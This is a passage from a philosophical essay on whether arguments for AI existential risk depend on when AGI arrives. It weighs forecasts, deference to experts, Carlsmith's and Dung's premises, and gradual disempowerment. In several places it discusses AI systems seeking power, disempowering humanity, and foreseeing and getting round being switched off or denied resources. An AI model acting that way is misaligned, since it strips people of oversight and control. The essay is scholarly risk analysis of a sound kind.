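Their complaint about material conditions partly applies to Dung, who borrows Cotra's projection of computing power and says little about where the electricity and data would come from. But the review covers only peer-reviewed articles in two databases, so it leaves out Cotra's report and Epoch AI's estimates of how far chips, electricity and data would limit training. It therefore shows that academic authors on existential risk have neglected these limits, but it doesn't show that forecasters have.

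The complaint about consciousness doesn't affect Dung's argument. The review itself quotes an earlier paper of his that defines dangerous systems by their superiority in areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking. None of these requires consciousness, and neither do Carlsmith's three properties.

Numbers can look more exact than they are, and the wording effects in the AI Impacts surveys are a good reason for caution. But leaving numbers out would make an argument harder to criticise. Dung's phrase "a significant probability" is more modest than Carlsmith's 65%, but readers can't tell exactly what probability it refers to.

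Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because it shows that many authors argue carelessly, and a careless argument can have a true conclusion. They also give few counts for their main findings, so a reader can't tell whether "many" means thirty papers or sixty.

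### Distraction from present harms

Another objection is that talk about future AI draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. Bender and Hanna describe a 2023 US Senate forum at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked participants for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna contrast these estimates, which they say have no basis in data, with the case of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in 2023 and held her for eleven hours. A facial recognition system had wrongly matched her to footage of a car thief.

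Swoboda and colleagues turn the popular versions of this objection into a formal argument. In slightly simplified wording:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
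2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find the argument "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but they think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Technology executives had influence over policy long before anyone discussed extinction. Politicians have also continued to act on present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which was aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite Grunewald (2023), who found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while concern about existential risk rose.

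Bareis and colleagues cite the same Californian bill as a sign that existential risk was shaping policy, and report that critics thought such proposals were steering the American debate away from immediate problems. Both readings have some support. The veto shows that concern about catastrophe didn't prevail, but legislators still spent months on the bill. It is hard to know whether they would otherwise have spent that time on facial recognition, and neither team measured this.

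One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter. By the same reasoning that applies to interested companies, readers should give little weight to the team's verdict on its own. But they can check the evidence themselves, and it includes concessions to the other side. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who resist regulation could draw attention away from present harms, and that priorities can conflict. For instance, removing biased material from training data might reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction.

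The distraction argument concerns the effects of asserting the timing premise. Even if every step of the argument were correct, AGI could still be twenty years away. A critic also cannot show that future AI gets too much attention without first considering how likely and how serious the danger is. If there were a good chance of disempowerment by 2040, a few months of a legislature's time would be well spent. Calling this attention a distraction therefore assumes an answer to the question that the timing premise helps to settle. Thorstad, who has argued in a blog post that existential risk distracts from near-term harms, can avoid this circularity because he has separate reasons for thinking the risk small.

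Someone can also favor giving AGI less attention without denying that it might arrive. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, ask policymakers to concentrate on who is answerable for AI systems while still taking long-term risks seriously. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that emphasizing AGI makes it harder for researchers to justify their choice of goals. A reader could accept either recommendation and still think AGI likely by 2100.

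### Predictions that bring in the money

In AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, researchers at the institute argue that the promise of AGI just over the horizon makes the present course of AI seem inevitable and tilts debates about its effects on society. Together with the claim that hype attracts investment, this gives:

1. Companies describe AGI as inevitable and close.
2. Investors and governments who believe this put more money into AI, and opponents see less point in resisting.
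3. So the description helps to bring about the investment it predicts.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that warnings of catastrophe attract investment. But a company that promises investors AGI is appealing for money much more directly, so their doubts don't settle whether short timelines are hype.

This argument, too, is about the effects of a claim, but these effects could make the claim more likely to be true. If the money pays for larger training runs and better research, capable AI will arrive sooner. A critic who thinks AGI is impossible can accept that hype attracts investment and say the investors will lose their money. But a critic who says hype is speeding up AGI's arrival can't also say the predictions are empty.

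The charge mostly affects premise 2 of Dung's argument, that someone will build the AI if people can, because premise 1 already assumes the effort to build it. Dung doesn't need to claim that AGI is inevitable. If enough people came to believe they could stop it, and then stopped it, premise 2 would be false.

Self-fulfilment also weakens the case for early dates that rests on the growth of training compute. Compute has grown so fast mostly because developers have spent more on each training run. If they spend more because they expect AGI soon, the growth is partly a result of that expectation and can't independently support it. The growth would also slow if investors lost confidence. At the recent rate of fivefold a year, compute increases tenfold in about 17 months. If spending stopped rising and only hardware prices kept falling, at the rate Cotra assumed, the same increase would take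 more than eight years. A loss of confidence could therefore delay AGI even if forecasters were right about how much compute it needs.

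## Whether philosophers may defer to forecasts

Few philosophers could build a model of training compute or survey thousands of researchers, so most of them rely on other people's dates. Deference means adopting a belief or probability because others hold it, without assessing their reasons. It comes in degrees. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that an AI system's advice should count as one reason among others and not replace the user's own judgement. Philosophers face the same choice with human forecasters. Carlsmith uses Metaculus and the 2017 survey as "quick data points" alongside Open Philanthropy's investigations. Bales and colleagues come closer to full deference, since their case for saying "soon" consists mostly of other people's forecasts.

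### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman, a philosopher of knowledge, asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust when she can't judge the question herself. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use.

| Evidence | What a philosopher finds on AI timing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Published models and explanations, which often depend on private judgement | Partly satisfied |
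| Agreement of other experts | Broad agreement that AGI this century is a serious possibility, but dates decades apart | Satisfied for the century, not for a date |
| Appraisal by third parties, including credentials | Credentials in AI or in general forecasting, none in dating AGI | Not satisfied |
| Interests and biases | Companies' interests are easy to see, but a bias shared by a whole field is not | Partly satisfied |
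| Track record | Some short-range forecasts have come due, but no correct forecast of AGI can have | Cannot yet be checked |

A novice can use an expert's argument by checking its premises and reasoning, or by watching the debate to see who answers the objections. Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every point and the other rarely manages to, the novice may infer that the first knows more. The dispute over biological anchors shows how risky that inference is. An onlooker might reasonably have thought that Cotra's side had the better answers, but within a year Cotra moved her own median forecast in the direction Yudkowsky expected.

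Credentials are a weak guide because it's unclear what an expert on this question would be. Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about the main questions in a field and the skill to answer new ones. In a weaker sense he also allows, an expert only has to know the evidence and what the leading researchers make of it. Many people are experts on AI timing in the weaker sense, but nobody can yet show that they are experts in the stronger sense. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that there is no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject matters more than superforecasters' skill at forecasting. The results of the 2022 tournament slightly favour the researchers, but it tested both groups on questions only a few years ahead.

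Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader who knows who funded a study can allow for this. A bias that affects a whole field is harder to allow for, because the other experts she consults will share it. Goldman mentions that researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. That could apply to academic AI researchers as well as to companies.

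Money can also affect the tests that forecasters rely on. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced the score of its o3 model. A forecaster who cited the score would have been relying on an interested party without knowing it, though this doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

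Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of expertise. He gives the example of a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Today only an astronomer can assess it, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check it by looking up. People who keep getting such predictions right prove their skill to others who don't understand their methods. Forecasts of AGI can be checked in the same way only once, when AGI arrives. Until then, a philosopher can check forecasts of benchmark scores, which recent panels underestimated, and has to judge how well a forecaster's accuracy on those predicts the accuracy of their longer-range dates.

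### When agreement adds no evidence

Goldman shows that the agreement of many experts can be no better evidence than the opinion of one. Suppose a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard the guru's opinion learns nothing from hearing it again from his followers.

The point holds even for people who don't follow anyone blindly. Let H be a hypothesis, such as that AGI will arrive by 2050, and suppose expert X already believes it. The extra evidence from a second expert, Y, depends on the ratio

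P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when it is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence, even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time. For Y's agreement to add evidence, Y must have some chance of noticing X's mistakes.

Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2050 a probability of 20%, then finds three sources that predict it. Each source, taken alone, is three times as likely to make that prediction if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. The table shows how far she should raise her probability.

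| How the three sources are related | Combined ratio | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 87% |
| Two rely heavily on the third but check it a little | 3 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 4.3 | 52% |
| Two copy the third | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 | 43% |

A few independent sources can therefore outweigh many dependent ones. Two independent sources of this quality give a ratio of 9, compared with 3 for a hundred copies of one source.

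Carlsmith, Bales and colleagues, and Google DeepMind's safety researchers all cite Metaculus forecasts and AI Impacts surveys, so someone who treats the three texts as separate support for short timelines counts much of the same evidence three times. The underlying sources may not be independent either, because Metaculus users can read the surveys and Cotra's report before they forecast.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, is inconsistent about whether different forecasting methods provide independent evidence. Its summary treats surveys, prediction markets and compute models as independent, and concludes that the evidence is stronger because all of them have moved towards earlier dates. A later chapter warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their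 errors correlated. The later chapter is closer to the truth, because researchers and Metaculus users both saw ChatGPT and GPT-4 appear, and if both groups overreacted, their agreement would reflect the same mistake.

Forecasters can use the same evidence without copying each other, however. Goldman points out that a second expert adds support if she examines the first expert's reasons, looks for objections the first missed and still agrees. Some forecasters have been this critical, such as the participants in the 2022 tournament who gave later dates than Cotra's model implied. According to the RAND review, people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation also disagree about timelines. Their disagreement makes it unlikely that they are all copying one source, but it also leaves a philosopher with no single expert opinion to adopt.

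### What ignorance supports

Defenders of the timing premise have an answer to all this doubt. Dung says the difficulty of prediction cuts both ways. It should stop people from being certain that AGI will arrive by some date, but also from being extremely confident that it won't arrive by 2100. Carlsmith similarly denies that the difficulty of forecasting entitles anyone to assume a very low probability, or to act as though it were very low. A reader could easily turn these remarks into a longer argument:

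1. Nobody can reliably predict when AGI will arrive.
2. So nobody should be extremely confident that it won't arrive by 2100.
3. So everyone should give its arrival by 2100 a significant probability.

Step 2 is reasonable, but step 3 doesn't follow from it. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance is not extremely confident that it won't arrive, yet few people would call 5% significant. Dung bases only step 2 on ignorance, and supports a significant probability by citing the progress of AI and the long time until 2100. Without that evidence, the argument would apply to almost any imagined invention, and a reader who gave each one even odds would have to expect about half of them by 2100. Thorstad relies on a similar thought when he demands unusually strong evidence from defenders of extreme growth.

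The principle of indifference is the traditional way to assign probabilities in the absence of evidence. It gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to choose between. Its main problem is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated this with a factory that makes cubes with sides up to two centimetres long. Indifference about the length of the sides gives an even chance that they are under one centimetre, but indifference about the cube's volume gives the same outcome one chance in eight.

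The same thing happens with compute. Suppose a reader knows only that AGI needs somewhere between 10²⁷ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, and that developers will be able to afford 5 × 10³⁶ by 2100. If she is indifferent between orders of magnitude, the probability that this is enough is

(36.7 − 27) / (41 − 27) ≈ 69%

If she is instead indifferent between numbers of operations, the probability is about 5 × 10³⁶ / 10⁴¹, or 0.005%. Orders of magnitude seem the more sensible choice when we don't know even the rough size of a quantity, but choosing them is a judgement about the problem. She also needs a reason to stop at 10⁴¹, because if the range went up to 10⁵⁵, the 69% she gets using orders of magnitude would fall to 35%.

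Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025), a commentary on *AI Survival Stories* by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, shows how unstable such numbers are for the whole argument about AI risk. In *AI Survival Stories*, humanity survives if the science proves too hard, people ban the research, the AI's goals are harmless, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. A reader with no information might give each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed. The probability of destruction is then 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

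Marco Grossi changes this figure without adding any evidence about AI. He argues that some ways of overseeing AI would themselves use AI with harmless goals, so they can't work if nobody can build such AI. Allowing for this lowers the chance that oversight works from 50% to 25% and raises the probability of destruction to about 9.4%. A similar adjustment for bans brings it to 10.4%. But there may be ways to survive that nobody has listed. The original figure halves to 3.1% if these are given a 50% chance together, and falls to 0.4% if they are counted as four separate ways with a 50% chance each.

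Grossi concludes from his first adjustments that even an ignorant reader should put the risk well above 6.25%. His later figures undermine this, because they come from the same method and point the other way. The range from 0.4% to 10.4% is better evidence that indifference gives no definite answer. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, also warns that an incomplete list of ways to survive may make the risk look too high. For example, some versions of a world with many superhuman AI systems don't fit any of the listed stories.

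Davidson's simple formula, which leaves out how AI systems work, can be used to test Carlsmith's remark that putting the chance of advanced AI by 2070 below 10% is "weirdly confident". The result depends on the chance of success one would have given the first year of research.

| Chance of AGI in the first year | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23% | 33% |
| 1 in 300 | 12% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 7% |

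A reader who starts from 1 in 1,000 gets a probability well below 10% for 2070, and that starting point doesn't look strange. Carlsmith could fairly argue for a higher one, because APS systems are an easier target than AGI. But his main reason for calling such low probabilities strange must still be the evidence from scaling and forecasts, since a reader without that evidence could reasonably hold them.

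### Ranges and suspended judgement

Some philosophers think that a person with poor evidence should have a set of probabilities, which they call an imprecise credence, rather than a single probability. A reader's credence in AGI by 2070 might cover everything from 5% to 80%. Imprecise credences suit what economists call uncertainty. Following Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, Grossi defines uncertainty as a situation in which the odds are unknown. In cases of risk, the odds are known, as with a fair die.

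New evidence changes every probability in the set. If the reader learns something three times as likely when AGI is coming by 2070 as when it isn't, her range moves from 5–80% to about 14–92%. A completely ignorant reader, who allows every probability between 0 and 100%, would have the same range after the evidence as before, because some of her probabilities would start low enough to stay close to zero however strong the evidence was. So even a range needs support from something besides ignorance, such as the spread of forecasts among well-informed people who disagree.

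A range of probabilities is still useful for Dung's argument. Suppose a reader's probability for premise 1 ranges from 20% to 80%, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the other four premises all hold if premise 1 does. The argument then puts the probability of disempowerment at no less than 10% at the low end of her range and no less than 40% at the high end, so she can assert that the risk is at least 10%.

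Adam Elga objected in 2010 that imprecise credences don't give enough guidance for action. Suppose someone offers the reader with the 5–80% range two bets, one after the other. The first wins her $15 if AGI arrives by 2070 and loses her $10 if it doesn't. The second wins her $15 if it doesn't arrive by then and loses her $10 if it does. If she takes both, she is guaranteed a $5 profit. But each bet has an expected loss at some probabilities in her range, so many rules for imprecise credences would allow her to refuse both. Defenders can answer that she should consider the two bets together. The objection still shows that a range needs a decision rule to go with it.

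Grossi is more sceptical, arguing that there is no sensible basis for a number or a range because nobody knows which ways of surviving are missing from the list. He cites cases where people failed to foresee what a technology would do. Engineers first developed the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first refused to patent the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones. These examples are good reasons for a wide range, but they don't show that every range is equally unreasonable, since we can still say that AGI is more likely to arrive by 2100 than by next week.

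Suspending judgement altogether is also difficult. Carlsmith thinks people can do better than "brute agnosticism", and observes that their actions will often express bets about the future even if they make no forecast. A government that prepares for nothing acts much as it would if it thought the danger small. A philosopher writing a paper can leave the date open, but this doesn't support the claim that AGI won't arrive this century. If she suspends judgement on premise 1, she has to leave Dung's conclusion open too.

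### The comparison with climate science

Philosophers who write about climate change rarely check the physics, and few people object. They can rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for the world's governments. In 2021 it reported a probability of at least 66% that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C. Climate science meets most of Goldman's conditions. Its methods are public, different kinds of measurements support the same conclusions, and scientists can compare decades of past projections with the temperatures that followed.

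The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the series. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full control over the content. This gives philosophers the kind of third-party appraisal that individual forecasters lack.

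On timing, however, a philosopher has little to adopt. According to the Australian Department of Industry's public summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, AI progress between now and 2030 could slow down or level off, continue, or accelerate rapidly. She can cite this range against anyone who says that experts have ruled out a plateau or an acceleration, but she can't use it to support a particular date, and it stops at 2030, well before Carlsmith's 2070 or Dung's 2100.

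The climate panel's range is wide too, but every value in it means substantial warming, whereas the range for AI includes both the outcome that would support the timing premise and the one a sceptic expects. The RAND review compares AGI forecasting with the early days of climate projection, when the stakes were already high but there were few independent models and little feedback on their accuracy. More committees won't fix this, because forecasters lack results to check their forecasts against.

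Respecting expertise on climate means accepting a finding that most climate scientists share, whereas on AI timing it mostly means accepting that the experts disagree. Public figures sometimes overlook this difference. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini 2025) describes how António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, presented the 2023 statement on extinction risk as a warning from the scientists who had developed AI. Fisher and Severini say this left out deep divisions among experts, including over whether AGI that transforms society is coming at all.

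### The costs of error

How much evidence a person should demand may depend on what happens if she is wrong. Philosophers call this inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist needs to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On AI timing, people who wrongly expect AGI soon may waste money and neglect other problems, while those who wrongly dismiss that possibility may fail to prepare for an irreversible disaster.

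This difference favours preparing even when the probability is fairly low. Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss if AGI arrives and humanity is disempowered, and r the chance that preparing prevents the loss. If p is the probability that this disaster would happen without preparation, preparing is worth it when

p × r × L > C

If L is 100 times C and preparations work half the time, p needs to be only 2%. If they work one time in ten, p needs to be 10%. Preparations could even do harm. Fisher and Severini note that people who believe AGI is inevitable have strong reasons to race for it, so warnings about an early date might speed up its development.

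But the harm a mistake would do is not evidence about the date. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people weigh the consequences. This division of labour seems right for the timing premise. Someone who gives AGI by 2070 a 10% chance may have excellent reasons to prepare for it, but she shouldn't report 50% just because a mistake would be terrible. Military planners already work roughly this way. As the RAND review explains, they prepare for serious and plausible events without first agreeing on how likely those events are.

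The two questions are easy to confuse when caution affects the starting assumption. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes how Cappelen and colleagues reverse the usual approach by having a decision-maker first assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then look for ways people might survive. This is sensible for someone who fears overlooking a danger. But Dung objects that if she then treats the result as a probability, she counts every way of surviving that she failed to imagine as destruction.

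### Deferring, arguing conditionally and assessing the evidence

A philosopher can defer to forecasters on the modest claim that AGI by 2100 is a serious possibility. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters both support it, and so do the AI Impacts surveys, even with the question wording that produced the latest dates. She should state the threshold and the question behind any figure she cites, and treat sources that share inputs as little more than one source. Deferring on a particular year is much harder to justify, because experts disagree by decades and nobody can check which of them are good at this kind of forecast.

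A philosopher can avoid most of the problem of deferring to forecasts by arguing conditionally, for example that disempowerment is likely if people can build AGI by 2100. She then needs no forecast, but her readers still need one to judge how worried to be. Dung partly does this in the probabilistic reading of his argument, where he invites readers to use their own figures.

The remaining choice is to assess the evidence directly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains why Goldman and his successors avoided this approach: experts have a significant advantage because of their training, so a novice who tries to settle the question herself will probably do worse. That is a good reason not to improvise an estimate of chip production in 2040. It is a weaker reason where training in AI doesn't help much. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about AGI depend heavily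 on three questions that technical knowledge can't settle:

- whether intelligence without biology is possible, and whether people could recognise it
- how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology
- whether new ideas will keep overcoming the bottlenecks that slow innovation

They want the debate to include more political theorists and philosophers of history, science, technology and knowledge. They go too far when they say that anyone who expects AGI must argue that technology will keep growing exponentially, because slower growth might be enough to produce AGI by 2100. The question about bottlenecks is also partly empirical, and data on research productivity bear on it. But philosophers are well placed to notice when someone uses a forecast for one threshold as evidence for another, or counts the same survey twice.

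A philosopher can also defer to forecasters on some points and assess others directly. The RAND review rates predictions of specific years as weak evidence, because they have no track record and depend heavily on the values that forecasters assume. It rates trends in computing power as highly robust, but warns that more computing power is not enough on its own to produce greater capability. A philosopher can therefore take the figures for computing power from the people who measure it, and judge for herself whether that much would be enough for advanced AI.

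## Whether the argument needs a date

A philosopher who distrusts forecasts of advanced AI could try to make the argument without a date. Carlsmith and Dung each give a date but don't treat it as essential. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne allow a few thousand years, and say the challenges they raise could also apply to shorter periods.

### Two ways to remove the date

The simplest way to remove the date from Dung's argument is to replace "by 2100" with "at some time" in each of the five premises. The conclusion is then that AI will permanently disempower humanity at some time. The argument is still valid. Premise 1, that humanity will be able to build AI capable of this, is at least as probable as before, because "at some time" includes the years after 2100 as well as those up to it. A technical plateau could still make premise 1 false. But the conclusion is much less informative, because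 it would be true whether AI disempowered humanity in 2035 or in the year 7000.

Another way is to drop premise 1 and claim only that *if* people become able to build such AI, it will disempower humanity. Someone who thinks such AI is impossible can accept this. The claim isn't a prediction of what will happen, but it still gives people a reason not to build such AI until they know how to make it safe.

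### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last two columns of the table show how the result changes if a reader alters one probability and keeps the other five.

| Premise, simplified | Carlsmith's probability (2021) | Result if this premise is certain | Result if it is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
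| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% | 1.3% |
| Some seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 12.8% | 1.3% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 0.5% |

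His own figures give

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

If the other premises stay fixed, Carlsmith's estimate of the risk before 2070 rises to about 7.5% when the timing premise is raised from 65% to 95%, and falls to about 0.8% when it is lowered to 10%. The drop is larger because a probability of 65% can rise by only about half but can fall almost to zero. A reader convinced that APS systems are a century away can therefore nearly stop worrying about the risk before 2070, while one convinced they are ten years away should worry only about one and a half times as much as Carlsmith did.

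In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A change of mind about timing can't explain the whole increase. Certainty about the timing premise would raise the estimate to only 7.9%, and he had allowed one or two extra percentage points for disasters that don't fit his premises. He must have become more pessimistic about some of the later premises too. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, so most of the possible increase comes from the premises about what AI systems would do and whether people could stop them.

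### Why the later premises depend on the date

Changing only the first number would be correct only if APS systems were equally dangerous whenever they arrived. Carlsmith doesn't believe this. When he explains his 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems, he mentions that fifty years is a long time to make progress. The 40% is therefore an average over early arrivals, which would leave little time for safety research, and later ones, which would leave more.

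Suppose this premise has a probability of 60% if APS systems become feasible by 2040 and 27.5% if they become feasible between 2040 and 2070. If the probabilities of those two periods are 25% and 40%, the weighted average is Carlsmith's 40% and the result is his 5.1%. The table varies only the timing of the systems' arrival.

| Feasible by 2040 | Feasible 2040–2070 | Timing premise | Probability of catastrophe by 2070 |
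|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 65% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 60% | 65% | 3.9% |
| 60% | 5% | 65% | 7.4% |
| 25% | 70% | 95% | 6.8% |
| 55% | 40% | 95% | 8.7% |

The timing premise has the same probability in the first three rows, but the highest risk among them is nearly twice the lowest. A reader who knows only that someone gives APS systems a 65% chance by 2070 is missing information about the risk that matters about as much as the difference between 65% and 95%.

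In the essay *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese 2022), Stephen McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research on alignment (making AI do what its designers want) would lower this chance by about one percentage point. On these guesses, the risk would be 42% for a superintelligence built in 2030, 22% for 2050 and 2% for 2070.

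If that is roughly right, a later arrival date makes Dung's premise 3 less likely. His premise 1 would still be true if dangerous AI first became feasible in 2095, but by then researchers would have known how to align it for two decades. Premise 3, that someone will build a misaligned version, would then depend on reckless developers who ignored the solution. Someone who defends premise 1 by pointing out how far away 2100 is should therefore lower her confidence in premise 3.

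McAleese's figures are too uncertain to do more than illustrate the point. He chose 50% because it lies between Ord's 10% estimate for the century, which already assumes serious work on safety, and the 90% or more he would expect without that work. He assumed steady progress because the remaining problems get harder as the easier ones are solved, but the number of researchers grows and their experiments become more relevant. If the risk fell by half a percentage point each year, it would still be 26% in 2070.

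Delay can also make things worse. McAleese thinks that cheaper computers would let more organisations build a superintelligence, including some that couldn't afford a safety team, and that a war between great powers could wreck cooperation on safety. The political circumstances matter as well as the year. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count the loss of human control among the dangers of an international race to superintelligence. They argue that China does not yet seem bent on such a race and that the United States should avoid provoking one. If they are right, AI that arrived in 2045 during a race could be more dangerous than AI that arrived in 2035 under an agreement.

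The speed of progress just before dangerous systems arrive may matter more than the date. Carlsmith expects that if AI improves gradually, people will see smaller failures first and respond with product recalls, laws and treaties. He points out that people have held back from human cloning, and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. If AI goes from harmless to overpowering within a year, people will have little chance to learn from smaller failures, whether that year is 2032 or 2092.

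The length of the period after arrival matters too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that people who rely on detecting and disabling dangerous systems will need increasingly reliable methods as AI grows more powerful. Suppose such systems already exist and oversight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing disastrously each year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 4% over 44 years and 95% over 3,000 years. A period of millennia therefore makes it easier to defend both the claim that people will build powerful AI and the claim that it will destroy humanity. Under Carlsmith's 2070 deadline, by contrast, APS systems that became feasible in 2068 would have only two years to disempower everyone, although they might be just as dangerous in the long run. This is one reason a later deadline would, as he says, increase his estimate.

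### What a date adds

A date makes the timing premise testable. If 2070 passes and nobody can build APS systems, Carlsmith's first premise is false, but waiting could never refute a claim that people will be able to build them "at some time". The test is rough, because Carlsmith says his premises aren't precise enough for a prediction market. And a missed date would refute only the claim that includes it. Simon was wrong about 1985, but this doesn't show that machines will never do all human work.

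A near date also connects the dangerous systems with present ones, which Carlsmith mentions as one way timing matters to his argument. If APS systems arrive in the 2030s, developers will probably build them with methods like today's, so experiments on current models are evidence about whether the later systems will seek power. If they arrive in 2300, they may be built so differently that those experiments provide little evidence about them. The argument would then have to rely on general reasoning, such as the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. Removing the date therefore makes premise 1 easier to defend but takes away much of the evidence that such AI will be misaligned and will try to disempower humanity.

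Finally, a date tells people whether they or their children will be affected. How much this matters depends on whose interests count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die unless technology prevents it. On this view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and in many versions of his model it is best to move quickly. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary, notes the same idea in his 2014 book.

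Bostrom doesn't dispute that superintelligence is dangerous, but he shows that someone can accept both an early date and a high risk and still not want a delay. This result depends on leaving out people not yet born, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* acknowledges that other important factors would affect which date is best overall. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he replied, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom considers, and he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

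### Whether a remote risk calls for action now

If future people count as much as present ones, disempowerment in 2300 would be about as bad as disempowerment in 2050. Someone who discounts future harm by 1% a year would disagree, because she would give a harm 100 years away 37% of the weight of the same harm today, and a harm 1,000 years away about 0.005%. I don't expect this kind of discount to persuade many people who take the argument seriously, because it is hard to see why suffering should matter less just because it happens later.

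A distant risk can be very bad even if there is little anyone can do about it yet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses a sceptic who wants to postpone work on most of the problems superintelligence will bring, because an aligned superintelligence could solve them for us. The paper's reply is that postponement makes sense for many problems but not all. Alignment is the clearest exception, since the sceptic's plan works only if people have already solved it.

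Swoboda and colleagues give a further reason to act before superintelligence arrives. They doubt that people could rely on later measures such as switching it off or denying it resources, because it could foresee them and get round them. But this doesn't show that people must act now. McAleese expects safety research to become more useful as the date approaches, because researchers will know better which methods developers will use. If superintelligence were certainly 300 years away, most technical work on it today would probably be wasted.

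Nobody knows that AGI is so far away, and some research takes a long time. Shah and colleagues distinguish safety measures that developers can apply whenever they need them from more basic research that might take many years to pay off. The rough probabilities derived earlier from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel were 20% for AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On those figures, if researchers start a twenty-year programme of basic research in 2026, there is a 60–80% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the time they finish. If they wait until 2046, the chance is about 40%. The case for starting now doesn't require a confident date, but it does require some probability that AGI will arrive within several decades, which an argument with no date at all doesn't provide.

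### Arguments that need less powerful AI

Some authors avoid part of the timing premise by arguing that AI could ruin humanity's future without being able to defeat it in a conflict. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well, partly because they depend on human work and thought.
2. Competition will push companies and governments to replace people with AI wherever it does better.
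3. As they do so, these institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to serve them.
4. Changes in one institution will make it harder to use another to put things right.
5. Humanity could therefore permanently lose its influence over its future, even if no AI sets out to take control.

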